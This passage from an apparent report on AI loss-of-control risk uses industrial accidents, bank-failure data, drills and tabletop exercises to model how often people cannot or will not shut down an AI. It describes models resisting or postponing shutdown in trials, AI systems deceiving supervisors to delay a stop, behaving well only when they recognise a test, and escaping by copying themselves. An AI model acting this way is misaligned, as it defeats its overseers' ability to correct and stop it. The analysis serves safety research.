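By the time the managers heard of the fire, it was probably too late to save the platform. At about 22:20 the burning oil ruptured a high-pressure gas line from Tartan, and Macleod and Richardson judge that Piper was doomed from then on. They think stopping the oil earlier would probably have helped, but releasing gas from the connected pipelines would not, because the pipelines held too much gas to empty in time.

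The stop window was therefore about 20 minutes for saving the platform, but it may have been longer for saving the people on board. Smoke killed 109 of them, and many were still sheltering in the accommodation block after the gas line failed, so less oil on the fire might have helped some of them survive. An analyst could classify the same delay as inability or unwillingness unless they stated which outcome the stop was meant to prevent.

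The public inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cullen, identified failures of communication and weaknesses in management control as the underlying causes. The energy secretary told Parliament that Cullen had also found workers and managers on Piper inadequately trained and prepared for a major emergency (Hansard, 1990). These findings concern Piper's operator, Occidental, more than the hesitation on the other platforms. Occidental also ran Claymore, but Texaco ran Tartan. Texaco would have borne the cost of shutting down Tartan even though its own platform was not on fire.

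### Seawater at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the operators lost the normal means of cooling three reactors. They could use fire engines to pump in water, but fresh water was scarce, and seawater would corrode a reactor so badly that TEPCO could probably never use it again.

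On the afternoon of 12 March, as the fresh water for Unit 1 ran out, the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, had his staff prepare to use seawater. A hydrogen explosion at 15:36 damaged the hoses, and seawater did not start to flow until 19:04. Inability caused most of that delay, since the staff were trying to inject water and could not.

After the injection had begun, a senior TEPCO official at the prime minister's office telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop because the prime minister, Naoto Kan, had not yet approved the use of seawater. Kan had been asking whether seawater could restart the nuclear chain reaction. TEPCO's head office supported the order. Yoshida announced over a video link that the injection would stop, but he had quietly told his staff to ignore him, and the water kept flowing.

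The dispute therefore caused no delay at Unit 1, although a more obedient superintendent would have interrupted the cooling. Concern for the equipment had more effect at Unit 3 the next morning. Staff had prepared to inject seawater, but a government-appointed investigation committee reported that Yoshida switched to fresh water after a call from the prime minister's office, where some people feared that seawater would mean scrapping the reactor. The fresh water ran out around midday, and staff switched to seawater within the hour.

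The committee's account does not show that using seawater from the start would have saved Unit 3, because fresh water cools fuel just as well while it lasts. Later analyses found that Unit 1's core had begun to melt on the first evening, long before anyone argued about seawater, so injecting it could only limit the damage.

A separate commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made in its 2012 report. It found that direct intervention by the prime minister's office had disrupted the chain of command. Yoshida was supposed to direct the response at the site, but his company and the government both gave him instructions. Either could delay the injection, and it continued only because he deceived his head office.

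### Why famous accidents cannot supply a rate

Investigators studied these cases because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases do not show that people usually hesitate over a costly stop. If a platform manager shuts down at the first sign of smoke and the fire goes out, there may be no public inquiry, and few people outside the company will hear about it.

Suppose an industry needs 10,000 costly stops over several decades and people delay 1,000 of them. If 5 per cent of the delayed stops end in a major accident, there are 50 such accidents. If 0.1 per cent of the 9,000 prompt stops do, there are nine more. Anyone who studied the 59 accidents would find a delay in 85 per cent of them, although people delayed only 10 per cent of all stops.

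More generally, let d be the true share of stops that people delay, and let k be how many times more likely an accident is after a delay than after a prompt stop. The share of accidents that involve a delay is then

kd / (1 + (k − 1)d).

In the example, d is 0.1 and k is 50. An analyst who knew k could calculate the true share of delayed stops from the accidents. But estimating k requires knowing how often prompt stops end badly, which requires records of the prompt stops that accident inquiries leave out.

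Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators describe each delay. The Davis-Besse supervisor's three-minute wait looks like patience because the pumps restarted. If they had failed again, the wait might have become the best-known mistake in the plant's history.

Nuclear analysts partly make up for the missing cases by studying precursors, which are events that could have led to an accident if more had gone wrong. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) explains that severe accidents are too rare to give a reliable frequency, so analysts place a precursor on an event tree and calculate the remaining probability of core damage. Davis-Besse is useful as a precursor because the crew's hesitation is on record even though the core survived. But precursors begin with something going wrong, so they do not show how often people act promptly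 enough to prevent a problem altogether.

### How elections delay the closing of failing banks

Bank regulators make a similar decision much more often. When a bank can no longer cover its losses, a government can take it over or withdraw its licence. Waiting usually increases the losses, but acting is unpopular with depositors, borrowers, employees and owners, and a government may prefer to wait until after an election.

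In *The Politics of Bank Failures*, Brown and Dinç (2005) tested whether governments delay acting on failing banks. They studied large private banks in 21 emerging economies during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within the seven-year study period, which gave them far more cases than any collection of famous accidents. They counted a bank as failed when the government took it over or it lost its licence, so the date of failure was the date the government finally acted.

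They compared, at different points in the electoral cycle, the chance that the government would intervene in a bank that was still open. Statisticians call this chance a hazard. A bank that never fails still contributes information, because the government could have intervened but didn't in each year the bank stayed open.

The researchers found that governments were much less likely to intervene in a failing bank before an election than after one. The difference remained after they controlled for the state of the economy, each bank's condition, loans from the International Monetary Fund and lasting differences between countries. It also remained after they controlled for early elections and for a new party taking office. The last two checks matter because a crisis can itself bring on an early election, and a new government may be more willing to expose problems it can blame on its predecessor.

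Suppose researchers observe 400 bank-years just before elections and 400 just after, and governments intervene 8 times in the first group and 24 times in the second. The intervention rates are then 2 and 6 per cent a year. If the banks were equally weak in both periods, the difference would show that elections changed the timing of interventions, even if governments acted at the right time in neither period.

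However, this comparison would not show how many stops politics had delayed. Governments may have postponed some of the 24 interventions until after elections, and each postponement lowers the earlier count as well as raising the later one. If governments would otherwise have intervened 16 times in each period, they postponed eight interventions, not the full difference of 16. Researchers need an estimate of the normal rate, perhaps from years far from any election, to work out how many were postponed.

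The data also do not show directly whether each bank should have closed. If a government keeps a hopeless bank open throughout the study, the data show no intervention, just as they would for a healthy bank. Brown and Dinç's comparison works because elections give politicians a reason to wait that has little to do with a bank's finances. For AI, analysts would need a similar outside influence on the decision to shut a system down, such as a product launch or the end of a financial year, and many cases before and after it.

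### Reluctance in human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis is the part of nuclear risk assessment that estimates how often people fail to do what safety requires. Analysts usually start with the task and adjust for its conditions. Ayoub and colleagues, for example, use generic probabilities that depend on how much time the operators have, how stressed they are and whether they have a procedure to follow. Where the researchers know little else about an error, they let its probability vary across a tenfold range.

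Such a scheme does not easily account for reluctance, which extra time can make worse. An operator with only five minutes may start feed and bleed at once, while one with thirty may spend most of them trying to avoid contaminating the plant.

Some methods therefore treat reluctance separately. IDHEAS, which the NRC developed with the nuclear industry, has a category for crews who understand that they must act but put it off. The analyst considers whether the action has a serious drawback, whether the crew has an attractive alternative, and whether they might misjudge how much time is left. The Davis-Besse supervisor had all of these reasons to wait. Such hesitation accounted for most of Hunter and colleagues' higher estimate for feed and bleed. The figure depends heavily on expert judgement, because very few crews have faced the choice in a real emergency.

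### What applies to AI

People who depend on an AI system are likely to hope, as the Davis-Besse supervisor did, that a cheaper fix is about to work. An engineer might want to patch a faulty agent or restrict its permissions before stopping a service that customers are paying for, and often that would be sensible. But the supervisor had calculations of roughly how long he could wait. Nobody has comparable calculations for an AI agent that may be trying to copy itself, so a manager who waits for a patch cannot know whether there will still be time to stop the agent if the patch fails.

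#### Speed

The older cases developed over periods ranging from minutes at Davis-Besse to months or years for a failing bank. AI incidents could fall anywhere in that range or be faster. If a system could spread in seconds, people would be unable to stop it in time, and hesitation would hardly matter. The evidence on reluctance is therefore most relevant to incidents that develop over hours or longer, like the break-in at Hugging Face.

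#### The number of parties

Piper Alpha is the closest match for an AI system that runs across several companies. The managers of Claymore and Tartan could see a distant fire but did not realise that they were contributing to it. Similarly, a data centre operator might hear of an attack without realising that the attacker was one of its customers. The managers also had formal authority to stop but still waited for permission. This suggests that a data centre operator would need both the legal right to disconnect a customer and assurance that it could act first and explain later, without being punished if the stop turned out to be unnecessary.

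Fukushima shows the opposite problem, in which too many people can interfere with someone who is already acting. Yoshida, the plant manager, knew the most about the state of the reactors, and his superiors nearly overruled him. A company could have the same problem if it lets its engineers halt a model but allows any senior executive to restart it.

#### A system that can influence the decision

The comparison with AI is weakest on deception. The Davis-Besse gauge misled the operators because its scale was too coarse, and it would have done so whatever they planned to do. An AI system might give its supervisors false information precisely when they were considering a stop, or offer them a convincing reason to wait. A failure rate from reactor control rooms does not account for this behavior, so it could be far too low for a system capable of deception.

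Failing banks are somewhat closer to the AI case, because the people who run them can hide losses and lobby politicians for more time. Regulators respond by sending their own examiners instead of relying on the bank's accounts. AI companies could likewise use monitoring that the suspected system cannot alter. But a bank's owners need time and political contacts to get a delay, whereas an AI system may already be talking to the people who would have to stop it.

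#### The cost of being wrong

A needless stop will often have less serious consequences for AI than it had in the older industries. Pumping seawater into a reactor ruins it, and an oil platform takes days to restart, but a company can usually switch a model back on within hours. Where an earlier version can take over, as it did when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, rates from the nuclear industry may overstate how reluctant people would be to shut a system down. Those rates may understate the reluctance at a hospital or an electricity supplier that can no longer work without AI, because a shutdown there could harm people immediately, while the danger from leaving the system on would still be uncertain.

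## Estimating how often each kind occurs

Accident records from reactors and oil platforms can supply one input to an estimate for AI, but they can't give a frequency on their own. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate a risk by multiplying the frequency of events that could start an accident, the probability that the rest of the sequence follows, and the harm. The loss-of-shutdown metric doesn't include harm, so it needs only the first two.

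### From warranted stops to permanent losses

An analyst starts with λ, the number of warranted stops per year under a stated standard. Let q be the chance that no effective stop exists when one is warranted. Let r be the chance that people fail to use an existing stop in time for one of the four causes of unwillingness. Good-faith errors need a separate rate. The yearly frequencies are then:

inability = λq

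unwillingness = λ(1 − q)r

The factor (1 − q) appears because people can only hold back a stop that exists.

Many of these failures would not count towards the metric, because people would eventually regain control. A system that nobody could stop on the first day might run out of money to rent servers, and a company that was unwilling to shut a system down for a week might then do so while it still could. The analyst therefore multiplies the frequency of each kind of failure by the share that become irrecoverable, called a for inability and b for unwillingness.

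In an example with invented numbers, shutting down an AI is warranted four times a year. In 1 per cent of these cases there is no effective way to do it, and in 10 per cent of the rest people choose not to. Inability then occurs 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 times a year and unwillingness 4 × 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.396 times, so unwillingness is about ten times as common.

If 25 per cent of the inability cases and 2 per cent of the unwillingness cases become irrecoverable, there are 0.010 permanent losses a year from inability and 0.008 from unwillingness, or roughly one a century of each kind. The 2 per cent is the chance of escape during a 20-day refusal at the lower of the two escape rates used earlier. At the higher rate, the chance is 18 per cent, and permanent losses from unwillingness rise to 0.071 a year, or one every 14 years. Nobody has measured the escape rate, and depending on which of the two is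 used, permanent losses from unwillingness are either slightly rarer than those from inability or seven times as common.

### How the choice of metric changes the best safeguard

The three views would report the same example differently.

| Metric | If 2% of refusals end in escape | If 18% do |
|---|---|---|
| Inability only | 0.010 a year | 0.010 a year |
| One combined total | 0.018 | 0.081 |
| Two separate figures | 0.010 and 0.008 | 0.010 and 0.071 |

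Under the looser reading of unwillingness, a blackout counts even though the switch still works afterwards. An analyst using that reading would skip the last multiplication and report up to 0.436 a year. Two analysts who agree on every input could therefore publish figures more than 40 times apart.

Suppose a government can afford only one of three safeguards. Better switches would halve q, a regulator who can order stops would halve r, and tighter limits on copying would make escape during a refusal ten times slower. The table starts from the 18 per cent case and assumes that the limits on copying don't help in cases of inability.

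| Safeguard | Inability only | Combined total | Separate figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.010 and 0.071 |
| Better switches | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.005 and 0.072 |
| Regulator | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.010 and 0.036 |
| Limits on copying | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.010 and 0.008 |

A government that counted only inability would buy the switches, because no other option changes that figure. If it looked at the combined total instead, it would choose the limits on copying and rank the switches last. Separate figures for inability and unwillingness lead to the same choice as the total and also show where the improvement comes from. Better switches slightly raise unwillingness, because they create more cases in which people could shut the AI down but don't.

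In the 2 per cent case, the switches would prevent about 0.005 losses a year and the regulator about 0.004. The government would therefore need some idea of how quickly systems can escape before choosing between the switches and the regulator, even if it knew exactly how reluctant people were.

### Incident reports as a source for λ

The paper *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites two reports on the summer's incidents, one from the UK AI Security Institute and one from OpenAI. Reports like these are the obvious source for λ. An analyst would apply the chosen standard to each report and count the stops that the standard required.

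The count depends on what the analyst treats as one event. The interventions on OpenAI's agents could count as one warranted stop or two, since staff intervened twice. Even with perfect records, a small count leaves the underlying rate uncertain. If an analyst observes four warranted stops in a year and they occur independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1.1 to 10.2 a year.

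The records are imperfect. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 22 experts, who worried that developers report their successes more readily than their failures. Incident databases may record that something happened without showing what the AI system contributed. The number of recorded cases can also rise because companies search harder for them, as happened at Anthropic.

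An analyst could collect more data by including cases where a less serious problem warranted a stop. A software company might halt a faulty coding agent every week, which would supply dozens of cases a year. But halting a coding agent disrupts little, so an analyst relying on these cases would overestimate people's willingness to stop an AI system that a hospital or a year's revenue depended on.

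### Shutdown drills as a source for q

If each drill independently fails with probability q, the chance that n drills all succeed is (1 − q)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when q is approximately 3/n, so a perfect record puts an upper bound of about 3/n on q at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that q is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 drills without a failure, or 25 years for a company that runs one a month.

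Few organisations could supply such a record. In 2026 ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, surveyed more than 3,400 of them. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 56 per cent did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39 per cent did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting one down. In an early summary, ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 32 per cent believed they could halt a system within an hour.

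ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12 per cent of respondents said their organisation had a documented process and tested it regularly. Those organisations are probably better prepared than the rest, so an analyst who used only their test results would underestimate q for everyone else.

#### Testing models by the thousand

Researchers can test a model's response to a shutdown request much faster than a company can run drills. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of AI agents at work partway through, inserted a shutdown request and observed what a model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 trials across seven models. Models refused, postponed the shutdown or carried on working in 0.8 per cent of trials based on one set of software tasks, 3.6 per cent of those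 based on another, and 1.4 per cent of those based on recordings of real developers' sessions.

The worst result was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks. Some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted finished work.

In the trials based on developers' sessions, four models never failed to comply. Each faced 3,000 requests, which would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1 per cent if the trials were independent. But the requests came from only 50 sessions, each with six kinds of request at ten points. If a model always responded the same way within a session, there would in effect be only 50 independent trials, and the bound would be about 6 per cent. Biyani and colleagues allow for this by keeping all the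 responses from one task together when they calculate their confidence intervals.

The way a request arrives also has a large effect on the failure rate. When the researchers removed the signature check on one set of tasks, the failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23 per cent. This caution may be justified, because an attacker could forge a request. When the researchers hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read, Fable 5 stopped for only 1 of 32, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. A drill therefore needs to send its request through the same channel as a real shutdown request.

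None of these percentages is q itself. A model that ignores a request may still be easy to stop, because its operator can end the program or cut the power. The results are relevant to q mainly where a request is the only quick way to stop a model, or where ignoring the request gives the model time to copy itself.

A full drill also has to include the time people take to notice a problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* warns that monitoring delays can make an otherwise sound control useless, and questions whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep up with an AI agent. If the agent can escape in ten minutes, even a switch that works instantly would be used too late.

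### Reference classes for r

To estimate r, an analyst can start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply an initial figure. Estimates for reactor crews facing feed and bleed range from 0.004 to 0.02. A company board has no written procedure and more to lose from stopping, so an analyst might raise the figure several times over, perhaps to about the invented 0.10. The size of that adjustment would be a judgement, and it would affect the answer as much as the nuclear data.

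Accident inquiries and bank records have the limits described earlier. The 2026 incidents don't help much either, because error explains most of their delays better than reluctance does. Counting every late stop as unwillingness would therefore inflate r.

### Asking people whether they would stop an AI

Researchers can also put people in an imagined crisis and observe their decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND held in 2025. The 50 participants played senior members of the National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, they first faced a cyberattack that had hijacked vehicles, robots and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, they learned that AI agents that no one controlled were responsible and were spreading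 around the world.

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they thought the government's ability to do so was poor. They also asked for estimates of the social and economic side effects of emergency measures. In this scenario, the participants were more worried about inability than about their own reluctance, although those side effects might have made them hesitate in a real crisis.

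The exercises provide very little information about r. Smith and colleagues report what participants discussed but not how each one voted. Even if the four groups counted as independent trials in which nobody refused, the results would be consistent with a refusal rate as high as 53 per cent. The participants also had nothing to lose by choosing a shutdown.

The scenario in a European series of exercises gave the government more to lose by stopping the AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure and harming a strategic asset.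 A rival then released an equally capable open-weight model, which took away most of the government's leverage.

The officials debated whether they were in a national crisis when they could have been responding to it, and afterwards asked for thresholds agreed in advance. This suggests that political risk and unclear triggers can both delay a decision, but three discussions are too few to estimate by how much.

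Researchers could measure the effect by giving all groups the same crisis, with a state-backed developer for some and an ordinary company for others, then recording whether and when each group ordered a stop. If 30 per cent of groups did not order a stop in one version and 10 per cent did not in the other, a study would need about 60 groups per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports that the team ran 52 exercises across nine scenarios in about a year, so running 120 would be a large undertaking. The result would show how much political consequences change people's decisions, but would not give the value of r in a real emergency. Girven says the purpose of RAND's exercises is to prepare people, not to predict what will happen.

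Opinion polls reach many more people but measure support for principles. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found in a June 2026 poll that majorities of US voters across party lines supported building the most powerful AI only if people can shut it down. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 US adults in July, and 80 per cent supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system. These results suggest that a shutdown might be politically popular before it happens. They do not show how people would react if the shutdown closed their bank's website or delayed an operation. The users who demanded GPT-4o back, for example, might well have agreed with the general principle.

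*It was Tragic* (2025), a laboratory experiment, came closer to an actual shutdown. Participants spent about two minutes working beside a robotic arm that made lifelike gestures, and then a researcher asked them to switch it off to prevent it from overheating. The experiment compared how different shutdown behaviours affected people's impressions of the robot. A similar design could measure reluctance if participants had to give up part of their payment to press the switch, although giving up a few pounds is very different from a company giving up revenue.

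### Structured expert judgement

When analysts in the nuclear industry lack data, they ask experts. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, in which experts make private estimates, discuss their reasons, and then revise their estimates privately. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from those ranges many thousands of times and calculates the result for each draw. This produces a range of possible frequencies, and readers can see how much of the uncertainty comes from each input.

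Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. They do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as disruption to the labour market. Gradual disempowerment is also diffuse and builds up over time, so the method does not seem to cover it either.

Jackson and colleagues report that few people understand both AI and a specialist field, and that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data. For r, an analyst could first ask experts to estimate delays whose length is already known, such as how long the Pentagon took to give up Claude, and then give more weight to those whose estimates were close to the true length.

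Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as additional estimators. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates come from the kind of system under assessment, and a capable model might bias its answers. The problem is especially serious here, because the models would be estimating how likely people are to be able and willing to switch such models off.

### Objections to the method

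*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* rejects quantitative modelling for loss of control on the grounds that every stage of it "breaks down". There is no established way to divide the path to loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how AI models tend to behave are too immature to supply inputs.

The method above avoids part of this objection, because λ, q and r concern ordinary stops that people attempt or neglect every year, which an analyst can observe without a catastrophe. The objection is much stronger against a and b, the shares that become irrecoverable, because nobody has observed a permanent loss of this kind.

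#### Inputs that rise and fall together

A company that depends heavily on a system may also neglect its off switch, which would make q and r high in the same places. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified. They also point out that five inputs, the number used here, form ten pairs that could be related.

Some pairs matter more than others. Suppose half of the four yearly stops involve heavily used systems, with q at 0.019 and r at 0.19, and half involve little-used systems, with q at 0.001 and r at 0.01. The averages are still 0.01 and 0.10. Calculating each half separately gives 0.393 cases of unwillingness a year, only slightly less than the earlier 0.396.

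The link between reluctance and escape is more serious. If 18 per cent of refusals end in escape among the heavily used systems and 2 per cent among the others, multiplying the averages gives about 0.040 permanent losses a year. Calculating each half separately and adding the results gives 0.068, because most refusals involve the systems that escape most easily. An analyst should therefore estimate b from systems that people are reluctant to stop rather than from AI systems in general.

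#### Rates that change as dependence grows

People may become more reluctant to stop AI systems as they rely on them more, and λ may rise as they deploy more systems. A single yearly figure would not show either change. *Characterizing the Probability Law on Time Until Core Damage With PRA* (Wortman, Kee and Nelson, 2020) shows that assuming a constant rate understates a reactor's risk if that risk grows between repairs and never falls below its starting level.

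Suppose permanent losses of the power to shut down AI currently occur 0.08 times a year. If that rate stays constant, the chance of at least one in five years is 33 per cent. If it rises by half each year, the chance is 65 per cent. The reactor result would not apply if safeguards improved faster than dependence grew, because the rate could then fall below its starting level. Whether the rate rises or falls, an estimate needs a date and an update at least once a year. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

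#### Systems that adapt

The 3/n bound assumes that every drill has the same chance of failure. This fits a worn pump fairly well, because a pump does not devise new ways to fail. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an advanced AI system might devise them, and compare modelling one to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. A record of 300 successful drills would be weak evidence about the next attempt if the system had just discovered a way around the switch.

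A system might also behave well only when it recognises a drill. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, behaviour that undermines control, such as evaluation awareness, is now a major practical challenge for safety testing. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of drills and always complies in those. Then only 30 of the 300 drills are evidence of how it would act in a real emergency, and the upper bound on q rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

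More realistic tests can reduce this problem. Outside judges found the ShutdownMod tests based on real developers' conversations much harder to recognise as tests than those based on standard tasks. But an analyst usually won't know what share of drills a model has recognised, so q could be well above the bound even if the model has passed every drill.

#### What happens after publication

If a regulator reported that a company had held back from one in ten warranted shutdowns, the company might act faster next time, which would lower r, as the regulator presumably wanted. But the company could also raise its threshold so that fewer shutdowns counted as warranted, which would improve the published figure without reducing the danger. Other companies might conclude from the report that holding back was normal.

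An outside body could make the figure harder to manipulate by setting the trigger and publishing λ next to r, so that readers could see a sudden fall in the number of warranted stops. It could also publish the figures for some companies a year before others and compare how the two groups behaved. An estimate of r would still describe how people acted before they knew anyone was measuring it.

### What the estimate can support

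The next table replaces the single invented values with ranges to show how uncertain those values are. Each range, from low to high, has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. The middle value for escape during a refusal lies between the earlier values of 2 and 18 per cent.

| Input (all invented) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted stops per year, λ | 1.3 | 4 | 12 |
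| No effective stop exists, q | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| An existing stop goes unused, r | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Inability becomes irrecoverable, a | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Unwillingness becomes irrecoverable, b | 2% | 6% | 18% |

If the errors are independent and symmetric on a log scale, permanent losses from inability fall between about 0.0007 and 0.14 a year, and losses from unwillingness fall between about 0.004 and 0.16. The range for inability spans a factor of about 200, mostly because of q. Neither range accounts for the chance that the method is wrong.

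A point estimate would therefore be misleading. A range is defensible if the analyst gives it in powers of ten, like Wisakanto and colleagues' coarse bands, but may not settle a regulatory question. If a government wanted fewer than one loss from inability per century, the range would run from far below that limit to 14 times the limit. Jackson and colleagues suggest using conservative, upper-bound estimates to enforce limits, and by that standard the government could not call the risk acceptable.

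Waiting for evidence would narrow the range only slowly. At the combined rates of 0.018 and 0.081 a year from the first example, the chances of ten years without a loss are 84 and 44 per cent, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower rate. The estimate for refusals is easier to check. A rate of 0.4 a year would mean about four refusals in a decade, and a much larger number would show that the estimate was wrong before many systems had escaped.

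Ranking the two kinds takes less information than estimating how often each occurs. Dividing the frequency of permanent losses from unwillingness by the frequency from inability gives (1 − q)rb / (qa). This ratio doesn't depend on the number of warranted stops, so an analyst can compare the two kinds without knowing how many incidents went unreported. With the ranges in the table, however, there is only about a 70 per cent chance that unwillingness is the more frequent cause, which is too uncertain for a government to decide which kind of failure to worry about most.

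Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can produce very different estimates of expected damage and still lead to the same ranking of safeguards. In this example, limits on copying that make escape ten times slower remove about 90 per cent of the permanent losses from unwillingness, whereas a regulator that halves r removes 50 per cent. The limits on copying are therefore the better choice whatever the values of λ, q and r, provided that each safeguard works as described and the two cost about the same.

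There is about an 80 per cent chance that they also prevent more losses than better switches, and they always would if they at least halved the share of inability cases that become irrecoverable. Their advantage over the regulator disappears for very fast systems. If a system would escape within about three days on average, it would still have a good chance of escaping during a 20-day refusal even if it were slowed tenfold, and persuading people to act sooner would prevent at least as many losses.
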